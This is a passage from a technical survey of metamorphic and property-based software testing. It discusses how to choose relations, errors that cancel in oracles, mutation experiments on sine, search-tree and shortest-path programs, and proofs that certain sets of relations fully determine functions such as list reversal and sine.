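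Swapping the two endpoints revealed failures more often than any other relation in the experiment. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the program searches. After a renumbering, the program still starts from the same place and follows corresponding connections in a similar order, but after a swap it starts from the other end. They advise testers to consider the program's algorithm and structure, and to prefer relations that make the second run as different as possible from the first. A fault is then less likely to affect both outputs in the same way. They do not define "difference", which could include the order in which the program executes its statements or the values its variables take.

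Cao and colleagues tested this advice on 83 faulty programs in seven groups, from student assignments to versions of bash, a command interpreter with about 60,000 lines of code. They compared six measures of the difference between two runs. The most consistent measure counted the *branches* (possible outcomes of decisions in the code) that only one run took. For each program, they calculated the correlation between a relation's average difference on this measure and the proportion of tests that violated the relation.

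The correlation averaged 0.75 across the groups. It ranged from 0.54 for the text-search program grep to 0.95 for the text editor sed, and was 0.82 for a group of shortest-path programs based on Dijkstra's algorithm. Counting statements instead of branches lowered the average to 0.28 and gave a correlation of −0.71 for programs that do arithmetic on very large integers.

Cao and colleagues began with 86 programs. They excluded two because they violated none of the relations and might have been correct, and one because it kept crashing. The correlation therefore covers only programs that at least one relation could expose, and does not measure how many wrong programs would satisfy them all.

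The program that returns the longest road is one such program for the shortest-path group. On every map, it satisfies all 20 of the group's relations, which are swapping the endpoints, nine exchanges, nine shifts, and doubling every length. Swapping the endpoints makes it search from the opposite end, as the advice recommends, but it returns 4 both times. Making the runs differ helps when a fault's effect depends on how the program carries out the search, but not when the program correctly computes a different function with the same symmetry.

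In *Optimizing Metamorphic Testing*, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2024) used information about the two runs to rank relations automatically. They report that their ranking increased fault detection by up to 31 per cent compared with a ranking based on code coverage, and reduced the time to detect a fault by 29 per cent compared with a random order. Their experiments included a program that aligns DNA sequences, a text-processing program and two machine-learning algorithms.

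Their score, which they describe as a measure of dissimilarity, combines the statements that either run executes and estimates how far an error in them could spread towards the output. Two identical runs could score highly if they executed a large part of the code. The results are therefore more direct evidence for choosing relations that exercise influential code than for choosing relations whose runs differ.

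### Expected values that come from the program under test

A tester can compare one output with an expected value instead of comparing two outputs of the same program, but this only helps if the fault cannot also change the expected value. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, studied this problem in an air traffic control simulator he had written. The simulator's property tests included metamorphic relations between two runs and checks on a single run.

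One of the single-run checks measured the width of holding patterns, the racetrack-shaped loops that aircraft fly while waiting over a fixed point. The width should be twice the aircraft's turn radius, and the test allowed the measured width to differ from this by up to 6 per cent. The test calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own turn-radius function with the simulated aircraft's actual speed.

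A mutant reduced the holding speed from 230 to 200 knots. At a fixed bank angle, the turn radius is proportional to the square of the speed, so the pattern shrank to (200/230)², or about 76 per cent, of its proper width. This 24 per cent error was four times the permitted difference, but the test passed because the expected width had shrunk by the same factor.

If m is the measured width, w the expected width and k the factor by which the fault changes both, then

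km / kw = m / w

The ratio is the same as in the correct program, so no choice of flight or altitude would expose such a fault. The fault that halves every distance in a shortest-path program also preserves the relation that the tester checks.

Canedo then changed the source of the expected value and reran the tests on the same 46 mutants of the holding-pattern code, with the same random inputs and no added checks. The original tests had killed 12 mutants. Writing the turn-radius formula into the test, but still using the simulated aircraft's speed, raised this to 13. Replacing that speed with the published holding speed for the aircraft's altitude raised it to 21.

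Taking the speed from the specification therefore recovered 8 of the 46 mutants. This number makes the improvement look broader than it was. The same three tests killed all eight, which Canedo describes as one symptom, and six of them changed the same expression, which selects the holding speed.

Canedo also introduced the weakness into a test that did not have it. The simulator prompts the controller when an aircraft is eligible for an approach, and keeps the prompt on screen through interruptions of up to four seconds. The original test measured each interruption from its own inputs and killed 18 of 19 mutants. No test could have killed the remaining one, because it behaves exactly like the original program. When Canedo made the test read the simulator's own timer instead, it killed only 14, because a mutant that miscounted the interruption now changed the number the test was checking.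 Canedo had predicted that the test would kill fewer mutants, but had identified only two of the four additional mutants it missed.

In another experiment, Canedo kept the tests the same and changed where the faults were. One test read an aircraft's vertical speed from the simulator and checked that a terrain warning appeared exactly when the aircraft was descending. He compared it with a version whose expected value did not depend on that speed. Both versions killed the same 21 of 57 mutants in the warning code. When he added mutants in the code that calculates vertical speed, the independent version killed 42 of 121 and the original killed 39. The three extra mutants were all in the vertical-speed code, so taking the expected value from the program weakened the test only against faults in the code that produced that value.

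This repair is not available for a metamorphic relation on its own, because the program produces both outputs and a fault anywhere in it could affect both. The tester has to either find a transformation, such as splitting B–C, that changes the error so that the outputs violate the relation, or add a reference value from outside the program.

Canedo added a requirement for collision warnings that when two aircraft come too close, the simulator should tell one to climb and the other to descend. Testing this requirement revealed a serious fault in which the simulator could tell both to climb if both were approaching to land. But the requirement does not specify which aircraft should climb, so a faulty program that swaps the two instructions still satisfies it. When Canedo reversed the choice for tied encounters, all 3,824 of the simulator's existing tests still passed.

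The study shows less clearly how often errors cancel in practice. Across four modules with 366 mutants, the property tests killed only three mutants that the hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests killed 64 that the property tests missed. The property tests still killed between 6 and 33 times as many mutants per test.

Shared errors explain only part of this result. In the holding-pattern module, 32 mutants survived the original property tests. Nine of them were killed once the tests no longer depended on the program's own values, but another 15 were in two functions that the tests never called. In a module for calculations with angles, the hand-written tests had already killed every mutant that any test could kill, so the property tests could not kill any more.

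All the measurements come from one simulator, and the same person wrote the program, both sets of tests and the study, with help from a language model. The property tests were of several kinds, so the totals do not measure the effectiveness of metamorphic relations alone. Faults can cancel algebraically no matter who wrote the tests, but who wrote them might affect how often this happens and how much it matters. Canedo found six places where the property tests took values from the code under test. Removing that dependence let the tests detect 12 more mutants, 11 of them from two of the six places.

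## How many faults relations miss in experiments

How many faults a set of relations misses depends on the faults, the relations and the source inputs, all of which the experimenter has to choose. In small experiments, one can often work out which choice let a faulty program pass. Larger experiments give detection rates, some of them very high. In an experiment with more than 4,000 mutants, relations written by students detected about as many faults as a test oracle.

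### Ten relations and one faulty sine program

Chen and colleagues tested their faulty sine program by checking ten relations on five source inputs (0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2), for which the program's output was correct. Half of the 50 checks exposed the fault, but the relations differed widely in how often they exposed it.

| Relation | Proportion of the five inputs that violated it |
|---|---|
| sin x = sin(x + 2π) | 0 |
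| sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 | 0 |
| sin x = sin(π − x) | 0.4 |
| sin x = −sin(2π − x) | 0.4 |
| sin²x − sin²y = sin(x + y) sin(x − y) | 0.4 |
| sin(−x) = −sin x | 0.6 |
| sin 3x = 3 sin x − 4 sin³x | 0.6 |
| sin x = −sin(x + π) | 0.8 |
| sin 5x − 5 sin 3x + 10 sin x = 16 sin⁵x | 0.8 |
| An identity linking the sines of three angles, of their sum, and of half the sum of each pair | 1 |

A tester who picked one of these relations at random would have had a one in five chance of missing the fault at all five angles.

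Some of the low rates are due to the source inputs, though. The relation sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 pairs 0 with π/2, π/6 with π/3, and π/4 with itself. The program was correct at all of these angles, so the relation could not fail, and its rate of 0 does not show how well it would detect the fault at other angles. The relation sin x = sin(x + 2π) was tested more fairly because its follow-up inputs were all new, but the program still passed every time.

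The formula for sin 3x could not fail at 0 or at π/6, where it uses only the sines of π/6 and π/2, but it failed at the other three angles. The formula with sin⁵x could not fail at 0 and failed at the other four. Both therefore exposed the fault at every angle where they could, although their rates are only 0.6 and 0.8. In total, at least ten of the 25 passes were inevitable because the check used only angles at which the program was correct.

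Only two relations exposed the fault at the angle 0, four at π/6, six each at π/4 and π/3, and seven at π/2. The experiment supports Chen and colleagues' recommendations to use several relations and to add random source inputs to the special ones.

### Eight faulty search trees

Hughes planted eight faults in the code for binary search trees, ranging from subtle to blatant. Three were in insertion. One discarded the existing tree, another added a second entry for a key already in the tree, and the third left an existing key's old value in place. Two were in deletion. One returned only the part of the tree below the deleted key, and the other searched in the wrong direction, so deletion worked only when the key was at the top of the tree. The last three were in the operation that combines two trees. Two relied on false assumptions about how the two trees' keys were ordered, and one sometimes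 kept the wrong value when both trees contained the same key.

Hughes wrote sixteen metamorphic properties that together detected all eight faults. The number of faults each property detected ranged from zero to eight.

| Metamorphic property | Faults detected, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Deleting a key from one tree, inserting it into another and combining the two gives the same contents as combining the original trees and then inserting the key | 8 |
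| Inserting a key into the first of two trees and then combining them gives the same contents as combining them first | 6 |
| Deleting a key from two trees and then combining them gives the same contents as combining them first | 6 |
| Inserting two different keys in either order gives the same contents, and if the keys are equal the last value wins | 3 |
| Combining a tree with itself leaves its contents unchanged | 1 |
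| Four properties about the empty tree | 0 each |

The property that detected all eight faults uses insertion, deletion and combination, so a fault in any of them can make it fail. The four properties about the empty tree, such as that deleting a key leaves it empty, run almost none of the faulty code.

The sixteen properties and eight faults form 128 combinations, and the property detected the fault in 45 of them. Many of the misses are unsurprising because the property does not use the faulty operation. A less obvious miss involves the property that inserting a key and deleting a different one gives the same contents in either order. The insert operation that discards the existing tree passes, because both orders end with a tree containing only the new key.

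The count of 45 also includes some misleading detections. Hughes's generator builds random trees by inserting keys, so the fault that creates duplicate entries made it produce invalid trees. These trees caused properties to fail for operations that were working correctly. Hughes therefore left this fault out of most of the analysis.

Small changes to a property can also make it miss faults. Hughes wrote weaker versions of three properties that applied only when the two keys were different. Each weak version detected one fault, while the full versions detected three, three and four. If an insert operation fails to update existing values, inserting two different keys still gives the same result in either order, so the weak property cannot detect the fault with any number of tests. A tester might well add such a condition, because the simplest form of the property is false when the keys are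 equal and excluding that case is an easy way to correct it.

Hughes also measured how quickly each kind of property detected a fault. The comparison included *model-based properties*, which check each operation against a simpler implementation, here a sorted list of keys and values. The five model-based properties, one for each operation, together specify the code completely. Hughes tested every pairing of a property with a fault it could detect, except those involving the duplicate-entry fault, and repeated each test 1,000 times with different random inputs.

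| Kind of property | Mean number of tests before a failure | Range across combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 5.8 | 3.1 to 9.8 |
| Metamorphic | 56 | 2.4 to 714 |
| Postcondition (checks the result of a single call) | 77 | 7.1 to 245 |

These averages leave out every combination in which the property never failed, so they measure how quickly each kind of property finds faults, not how many it misses. A slow property can still miss a fault in practice, because Hughes's tool runs 100 tests by default. If each test had the same independent chance of failing, a run of 100 would expose the fault in the slowest metamorphic combination only about 13 per cent of the time.

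How quickly a property finds a fault depends on what each test checks and which inputs it uses, as well as on which wrong programs the property allows. For the same fault in the combining operation, a postcondition needed 50 tests on average and a model-based property 8.4, although the two are logically equivalent. The model-based property compares the whole contents of the resulting tree, while the postcondition looks up one random key, which the fault often did not affect. Some faults also appear only when two random keys are equal, which was true of about 3.3 per cent of pairs with the tool's standard integers. Drawing keys from a smaller range raised this to 9.3 per cent.

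### Student-written relations compared with an oracle

Hughes both wrote the properties and planted the faults, which could have made the properties look better or worse than they would in ordinary use. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014), students wrote the relations and a tool produced the mutants. The results are the strongest evidence that a modest set of relations can detect most faults.

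The experiment used five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines. The programs find the nearest neighbours of a point, simplify a finite automaton (an abstract machine with a fixed number of states), pack items into several knapsacks, multiply sparse matrices, and choose sets that together cover a given collection. The students had no experience of metamorphic testing. After three hours of training, each worked alone on a program for up to 90 minutes. Trainers discarded 11 invalid relations, leaving 99.

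The relations exposed three real faults in the original programs before the experimenters had created any mutants. One line of the matrix program set the wrong element of an array to 1, and 17 of the 22 relations for that program detected this. In the knapsack program, 19 of the 27 relations detected one wrong variable, and 11 detected another, an item's weight used in place of its profit. The other 16 missed this second fault, but anyone using all 27 would have found it.

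The experimenters corrected these faults and used a mutation tool to make 4,733 mutants, each with one small change such as a different arithmetic or comparison operator. They compared metamorphic testing with two kinds of random testing. One had no oracle and could detect a mutant only if it crashed. The other also compared each output with that of the corrected program, which served as the oracle. If C is the number of mutants that testing without an oracle detected, O the number that testing with the oracle detected, and M the number that metamorphic testing detected, then the *oracle imitation measure* is

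(M − C) / (O − C)

A score of 0 means the relations detected no more mutants than crashes alone did, and a score of 1 means they detected as many as the oracle. For example, if crashes reveal 100 mutants, the oracle 500 and a relation 460, the relation scores 0.9.

| Program | Mutants | Relations | Relations scoring below 0.1 | Relations scoring 0.9 or more | Score of all relations together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
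| Nearest neighbours | 698 | 16 | 5 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Finite automaton | 1,660 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 2 | 7 | 1.02 |
| Sparse matrices | 212 | 22 | 3 | 5 | 1.18 |
| Set cover | 258 | 18 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 |

Of the 99 relations, 19 reached 0.9 on their own and just over half scored at least 0.5. Fourteen scored below 0.1, hardly better than checking only for crashes. On average, three to six randomly chosen relations, depending on the program, were enough to reach 0.9 when combined.

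In 30 of 51 cases, the relations that one student wrote for one program scored at least 0.9. In three cases, they scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Every team of four to seven students scored at least 0.95, although the students in a team had worked separately.

Varied sets of relations detected more mutants overall than random sets of the same size, but for two of the five programs the gain in the average was not statistically significant. To make the varied sets, the experimenters had four experienced assessors group the relations that seemed similar to them, then drew relations from different groups. The assessors disagreed about what counted as similar, and one divided the relations for the finite automaton program into 4 groups while another divided them into 13.

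### How relations can score higher than an oracle

Relations cannot detect more faults than an oracle that checks every output on the same inputs, although a score above 1 seems to suggest they can. If a program violates a valid relation, at least one of the outputs is wrong, and the oracle would have found it.

But the oracle and metamorphic testing used different inputs. The oracle checked 1,000 random inputs, while metamorphic testing used some of those as source inputs and generated follow-up inputs from them, keeping the total at or just below 1,000. For example, if each of the 22 relations for the matrix program needed one source input and one follow-up input, metamorphic testing would use 43 random inputs and 946 follow-up inputs. Some of the follow-up inputs exposed mutants that none of the 1,000 random inputs had exposed, so M could be larger than O.

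This helps a tester, because a relation supplies new inputs as well as a way to check them. It also makes the score harder to interpret, because the score compares how many mutants each method detected, not which ones. Suppose crashes reveal 100 mutants and the oracle reveals 200. If the relations miss ten of those 200 but their follow-up inputs expose ten others, M is also 200 and the score is 1. The set cover program's score of 1.00 therefore doesn't establish that the relations detected every mutant the oracle did.

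The choice of oracle matters more for measuring what relations miss. Liu and colleagues treated the corrected programs' outputs as correct, and these programs satisfied all the students' relations. If a corrected program still contained a fault that no relation detected, the experiment would have counted its wrong outputs as correct. The experimenters knew about the three real faults because the relations had detected them, so the results cannot show how many real faults the relations all missed.

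### Property tests and unit tests in Python projects

More recent measurements cover larger collections of software, but they concern property-based tests in general. *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) examined 426 programs that use Hypothesis, the most popular Python library for such tests, and measured how well the tests of 40 projects detected mutants. On average, each property test found about 50 times as many mutants as a *unit test*, which usually checks the result of one chosen example.

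Canedo, who used the study as a baseline for his own measurements, reports that the two kinds of test together detected 1,610 mutants. Unit tests detected 1,365 of these and property tests 467. These totals can be consistent with the previous result because the projects had far more unit tests. The property tests missed 1,143 mutants that unit tests found, 71 per cent of the total, but found 245 that the unit tests missed. Unit tests detected more mutants in 32 projects and property tests in six, and the other two were ties.

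In Canedo's air traffic control simulator, the overlap was much greater, and property tests detected only three mutants that the other tests missed. Neither result gives a detection rate for metamorphic relations, because both sets of tests mixed different kinds of property. In the Python projects, Ravi and Coblenz found that property tests that looked for exceptions, checked whether a collection included an item, or checked the type of a result were more than 19 times as effective as other kinds. Such checks usually need only one run of the program, so they are not metamorphic relations.

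In the Python study, the property tests needed at most 20 random inputs to find 76 per cent of the mutants they detected, and at most 350 to find 96 per cent, a figure that Canedo also reports. Running the same tests for longer would therefore have found few of the mutants they missed. Detecting most of those would require a different property, a different way of generating inputs, or a test of code that the existing properties did not reach.

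### Faults that mutants do not represent

The high scores in the experiment with students depend on the kinds of fault it included. Just, Jalali and colleagues note in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014) that the full set of faults in a program is usually unknowable, and that researchers often use mutants instead. A mutant is a working program with a small change, so it still reflects the programmer's plan, choice of algorithm and understanding of the task.

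A programmer who misunderstands a task can write a program that perfectly implements the wrong plan. Suppose the task is to find which of two points, A at (3, 3) or B at (0, 5), is nearer to (0, 0) by straight-line distance. A is about 4.24 away and B is 5 away, so the correct answer is A. A programmer who thinks of distance along a grid of streets would instead add the horizontal and vertical distances. That gives 6 for A and 5 for B, so the program returns B.

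This program satisfies several natural relations. Listing the points in a different order, reflecting them all in the horizontal axis or doubling all their coordinates leaves the nearest point unchanged under either definition of distance. Rotating all the points by 45 degrees about (0, 0) exposes the mistake, because the street distances become about 4.24 for A and 7.07 for B, and the program changes its answer to A. A tester who also thought in terms of street distances would have no reason to write the rotation relation, and might reject it as invalid.

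Turning the correct distance formula into the wrong one takes several coordinated changes, but each mutant in the experiment contained only one. Liu and colleagues also made misunderstandings unlikely by choosing programs with clear specifications, checking those specifications carefully and giving them to the students. They acknowledge that mistakes in a specification make metamorphic testing less effective. The real faults that the relations revealed, a wrong index and two wrong variable names, were also small slips like those simulated by mutants.

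A small mistake can still produce a function that satisfies many relations. The shortest-path program that returns the length of the longest road differs from the correct one in a single operation. Mutants can therefore include such faults, but these may make up a different share of a tool's mutants than of programmers' mistakes.

Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a few relations might be enough. They assume the *competent programmer hypothesis*, which holds that a faulty program is usually close to the correct one. Suppose the correct function f and the function g computed by the faulty program are different polynomials of degree at most d. Then f − g has at most d roots, so f and g agree on at most d inputs. If there are N possible inputs, the probability that f and g agree on a randomly chosen one is at most d/N, which is usually tiny. Several randomly chosen inputs would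 almost certainly distinguish them.

Their argument is a good one for testing with known answers, but it does not show that a few metamorphic relations are likely to be enough. They compare each correct input-output pair to a relation because a correct program must satisfy both, but a pair is a reference value and constrains the program differently. For example, suppose the correct function is f(x) = x² and a faulty program computes g(x) = 2x². The two agree only at x = 0, so one reference value for any other input would expose the fault. Checking the relation that x and −x give the same output would never expose it, because g satisfies that relation for every x.

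The experiment is better evidence than this argument. It gives good reason to expect that several varied relations will catch most small coding errors in short algorithmic programs, even if the people writing the relations have had little training. It gives much less reason to expect them to catch a consistent misunderstanding, because it did not test for one. The programs were simple enough for students to understand within a day, and Liu and colleagues expect that more complicated systems may need more relations.

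### Which undetected mutants count

An *adequacy criterion* is a rule for deciding whether a set of tests is thorough enough. A common measure of thoroughness is the *mutation score*, the percentage of mutants that the tests kill. It excludes *equivalent mutants*, which behave exactly like the original program. When the tests check a property instead of the correct output, the score depends heavily on which other mutants the experimenter excludes.

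*Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) proposes a score for tests of a property φ. A test kills a mutant only if the fault affects the output in a way that violates φ. The score leaves out mutants that differ from the original only in ways irrelevant to φ, which the paper calls φ-trivially different. A set of tests is adequate for a given set of mutation operators (the kinds of change the tool can make) if it kills all the remaining mutants those operators can generate.

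Suppose φ is the relation sin x = sin(180 − x), and a tool makes 100 mutants of a correct sine program. Ten are equivalent to the original. Another 30 are wrong but satisfy the relation for every angle, as the half-sine program does. The other 60 violate it for at least one angle, and the tests kill 54 of them. The ordinary mutation score excludes only the ten equivalent mutants, so it is 54 out of 90, or 60 per cent. The property-based score also excludes the 30 wrong mutants that satisfy the relation, so it is 54 out of 60, or 90 per cent.

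Both scores can be useful. The 90 per cent shows that the tester has chosen source inputs that test this relation well. The 60 per cent also reflects how many wrong programs satisfy the relation. Inputs that killed all 60 mutants the relation can detect would be adequate for the relation but would still miss one third of the wrong mutants.

When a mutant survives, the tester may not know whether a new source input would kill it or whether it satisfies the relation on every input. Identifying every φ-trivially different mutant is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly in all cases.

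Other researchers avoid the problem by choosing mutants that are certain to violate a property. *Etna* (2026) describes a platform for comparing methods of generating test inputs. It uses mutants selected by hand so that each one violates some part of the specification. A mutant therefore survives only if the generator did not produce the right input in time. This makes the comparison between generators fair, but the results cannot show how many faults the specification would miss.

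*Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) uses a similar method to assess tests written by a language model. The experimenters ask a language model for mutants that break a stated property, run the test on each one and calculate the percentage it kills. They count the property as covered if the test kills at least one. They chose this method because ordinary mutants, made by changing the source code, may not violate the property. The calculation therefore excludes programs that satisfy all the properties but return wrong answers, even when a test covers every stated property and kills every mutant made for them.

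## Which sets of relations do fix the intended function

For some functions, a short list of relations excludes every wrong program. A *sufficient set of relations* is one that only the intended function satisfies, and it may include reference values. For example, only the length function returns 0 for the empty list and increases by 1 whenever an item is added.

### One reference value per orbit

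If the relations let a tester calculate every output in an orbit from the output for one input, a reference value for that input fixes the outputs for the whole orbit. One such value per orbit therefore fixes the function.

Invariance relations always meet this condition, because all the outputs in an orbit are equal. In the example of the sums from 0 to x, two invariance relations left nine functions and two orbits, {0, 3, 4, 7} and {1, 2, 5, 6}. Knowing that the output is "even" for 0 and "odd" for 1 leaves only the correct function. One reference value would not be enough, since a program could still return anything on the other orbit.

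The tester's choice of input can matter with equivariance relations. Suppose the intended function is 2ˣ for positive whole numbers x. Doubling the input squares the output, so f(2x) = f(x)², and the inputs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on form an orbit. The tester can calculate 4, 16, 256 and every later output from f(1) = 2. Knowing f(2) = 4 also gives the later outputs, but leaves f(1) as either 2 or −2.

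When there are infinitely many orbits, the tester needs a rule that supplies the reference values. Chen and colleagues discuss a program that returns the median of three numbers. Reordering the numbers leaves the median unchanged, and repeatedly swapping the first two numbers or the last two can produce every order. A program that returns the smallest number also satisfies both swap relations. But every orbit contains the three numbers in increasing order, where the median is the second number. Requiring f(a, b, c) = b whenever a ≤ b ≤ c therefore completes the specification.

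The sine function also has infinitely many orbits under its invariance relations, one for each angle from −90 to 90 degrees, and no equally simple rule gives the sine of each angle. Determining the function requires relations that connect different orbits.

### Reversing a list

List reversal has a complete specification of the same kind as list length. Writing ++ for joining two lists, it consists of

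f([ ]) = [ ]
f(xs ++ [a]) = [a] ++ f(xs)

Every list grows from the empty list by adding items at the end, so these two lines determine every output.

A tester might instead choose two relations that look at least as strong:

f(xs ++ ys) = f(ys) ++ f(xs)
f(f(xs)) = xs

The identity function satisfies the second relation but violates the first. However, a program that reverses a list of numbers and changes the sign of each number satisfies both. It turns [1, 2, 3] into [−3, −2, −1], and running it again restores the original list.

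The programs that pass are exactly those that reverse the list and apply to every item a function σ, where applying σ twice returns the original item. If xs and ys are both empty, the first relation requires f([ ]) to be twice as long as itself, so f([ ]) must be empty. The second relation prevents f from returning the same output for two different lists, so f([x]) cannot also be empty. If f([x]) had two or more items, applying f again would return at least two items instead of [x]. So f([x]) contains exactly one item, σ(x), and the second relation requires σ(σ(x)) = x.

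Adding the requirement f([x]) = [x] makes σ leave every item alone. The first relation then gives

f([x₁, x₂, …, xₙ]) = f([x₂, …, xₙ]) ++ [x₁]

If f correctly reverses every list of n − 1 items, it correctly reverses every list of n items. By induction, f is correct for all lists. The relation f(f(xs)) = xs follows from the others, so it rules out no further functions.

The requirement f([x]) = [x] gives a reference value for each possible item. For lists of integers, another metamorphic relation can replace it, namely that adding 1 to every number in the input adds 1 to every number in the output. Then σ(x + 1) = σ(x) + 1, so σ adds the same constant c to every integer. Applying σ twice adds 2c but must also restore the original number, so c is 0.

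Together, these three relations fix reversal on lists of integers without any reference values, although none of them does so alone.

### Additive functions on the integers

A single relation can also connect inputs that no simple transformation groups together. Consider

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

for all integers x and y. As Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, point out, the functions that satisfy this are exactly f(x) = bx for some constant b. They call such functions linear.

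Setting x and y to 0 gives f(0) = 2f(0), so f(0) = 0. Adding 1 repeatedly gives f(2) = 2f(1), f(3) = 3f(1) and so on. For negative inputs, f(−x) + f(x) equals f(0), so f(−x) = −f(x). The value of f(1) therefore determines every other output.

If the program should multiply by 7, either of the reference values f(1) = 7 and f(10) = 70 excludes every other linear function. But f(0) = 0 excludes none of them, because every multiple of 0 is 0.

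### The sine function

Three of the relations that Chen and colleagues used for the sine are

f(−x) = −f(x)
f(π − x) = f(x)
f(3x) = 3f(x) − 4f(x)³

The third relation, the triple-angle formula, connects angles that the other two do not. It is also nonlinear, so it excludes ½ sin x, which the other two allow. But all three relations are still satisfied by the function that always returns 0, by −sin x, and by sin kx for every odd number k. For example, if f(x) = sin 5x, then f(3x) is the sine of three times the angle 5x, and the triple-angle formula holds for that angle as for any other.

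Reference values exclude some of these functions. The table shows which survive each additional requirement on its own.

| Added requirement | 0 | −sin x | sin 3x | sin 5x | sin 17x | sin 25x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(π/2) = 1 | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| f(π/6) = 1/2 and f(π/4) = √2/2 | fails | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| f(π/3) = √3/2 | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | passes |
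| f never decreases from 0 to π/2 | passes | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The function sin 25x is correct at all five angles that Chen and colleagues used as special values, because 24 times each angle is a whole number of full turns. Adding more angles of this kind would only raise the smallest k above 1 for which sin kx passes. The last requirement excludes every k above 1, since sin kx peaks at π/(2k) and then falls. It allows the constant function 0, but f(π/2) = 1 excludes that.

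The three relations, the value at π/2 and the requirement that f never decrease from 0 to π/2 are in fact sufficient. No other function satisfies them, including functions that are not of the form sin kx. The proof calculates the sine one angle at a time. Let y be the output for π/6. Three times π/6 is π/2, so the triple-angle formula requires

1 = 3y − 4y³

The solutions are 1/2 and −1. The relation f(−x) = −f(x) implies f(0) = 0, and f does not decrease, so y must be 1/2. For π/18, or 10 degrees, the equation becomes 1/2 = 3y − 4y³, with solutions of about 0.174, 0.766 and −0.940. Only 0.174 lies between f(0) and f(π/6).

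Dividing angles by three in this way, and using the other two relations for angles outside the range from 0 to π/2, fixes the outputs at angles arbitrarily close together. A function that never decreases can then take only one value at each angle between them. The inequality is essential because the triple-angle formula alone gives several possible outputs for each smaller angle.

Collecting more equations is no substitute for a proof like this. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, describe a system that searches for equations expressing a function's value at one input through its values at other, randomly chosen inputs. The best version found such equations for 64 of 80 mathematical functions. One of the equations it lists for the hyperbolic sine is

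f(x)² − f(y)² = f(x + y) f(x − y)

Chen and colleagues used the same equation to test the ordinary sine, but f(x) = x satisfies it too, since x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y). Erata and colleagues list f(xy) = f(x) + f(y) for the logarithm, and this holds for any base. One reference value can distinguish the bases, which no number of equations that hold for every base could do.

### Combining two search trees

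Hughes gives a sufficient pair of relations for the operation that combines two binary search trees, called union. They are

union(empty, t) = t
union(insert(k, v, t), t′) ≃ insert(k, v, union(t, t′))

where k is a key, v its value, and ≃ means that two trees have the same contents. The second relation allows the tester to insert a key either before or after combining the trees.

The argument, which Hughes credits to Koen Claessen, is by induction on the size of the first tree. If that tree is empty, the first relation gives the result. Otherwise, the tree is the result of inserting a key into a smaller tree, and the second relation gives the contents of the union from the contents of the union for that smaller tree.

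The relation about the empty tree detected none of Hughes's planted faults, but the set is not sufficient without it. The insertion relation alone would allow a program that always returns the first of its two trees, because inserting a key into the first tree would also insert it into the output. The empty-tree relation excludes this program because it requires that combining the empty tree with t return t.

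The induction assumes that insertions alone can build every tree. This may be false, because deleting a key or combining two trees might produce a tree that insertions cannot. For example, a delete operation might leave an entry in place and mark it as deleted. If union ignored these marks, deleted keys would reappear in its output, but testing the two relations on trees built by insertion would never reveal this.

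Hughes tests the assumption with a function that lists the insertions needed to rebuild a given tree, taking each node's key before the keys below it. Performing these insertions should return exactly the same tree. Checking this on randomly generated trees would prove nothing, because the generator builds them by insertion, so Hughes also checks trees returned by delete and union. The check has to compare the trees' exact structure, because an operation could behave differently on two trees with the same contents but different structures.

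The second relation shows only that two trees have the same contents, so the induction also requires that inserting the same key into each gives trees whose contents still match. Hughes tests this separately, on pairs of trees made by inserting the same entries in different orders.

Even then, the two relations fix union only in terms of insert. If insert is wrong, they can require union to be wrong too. A complete specification of the search tree must also fix the results of lookup, because lookup returns ordinary values that users can see. Hughes cites Guttag and Horning's conditions for *sufficient completeness*, under which a set of equations determines the result of every such operation.

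### Relations that hold for most random inputs

The proofs so far assume that the program satisfies the relations on every input, but a tester usually checks only a small sample. Whether passing those checks shows that the program is correct for most inputs depends on the relation.

Consider a program that should return the remainder when a whole number is divided by 7. There are 7,168 inputs, from 0 to 7,167, and addition wraps around to 0 after the last one. Since 7,168 is a multiple of 7, the wrap does not disturb the remainders. A valid relation is

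f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1

where the addition on the right wraps around to 0 after 6. Together with f(0) = 0, this relation fixes the function. But suppose the program is correct for the first half of the inputs and adds 3 to the remainder, with wraparound, for the second half. It violates the relation at only two inputs, 3,583 and 7,167, so a random test would almost never expose a program that is wrong half the time.

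The same program, however, violates the additivity relation, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), for about five-eighths of all pairs of inputs. For example, when both inputs are in the second half, the right side contains two extra 3s, while the left side contains at most one.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved a guarantee for a test that chooses two inputs at random and checks whether the program satisfies additivity for them. *Stability of approximate group actions* (2020) gives a convenient form of this guarantee. If a program differs from every additive function on at least a fraction ε ≤ 1/3 of the inputs, a single random test exposes it with probability at least ε/2.

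If ε is 0.1, each test has at least a 5 per cent chance of exposing the program, so 90 tests expose it with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The same 90 tests are enough whether there are a thousand possible inputs or a trillion. The theorem applies to functions between any two finite *groups*, which are sets with an operation such as addition with wraparound. A *homomorphism* is a function that preserves the operation, as an additive function does. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) notes that the test never rejects a linear function, and that any test needs at least roughly 1/ε runs of the program.

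Passing the test is evidence that the program is close to some additive function, but that function may not be the intended one. The remainder example has seven additive functions, which multiply the input by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 before taking the remainder. If the program were exactly additive, checking that f(1) = 1 would confirm that it computes the intended one. But a program that returns 1 for the input 1 and the remainder of 2x for every other input would probably pass both checks, because fewer than one random pair in 2,000 involves the input 1, as either number or as their sum.

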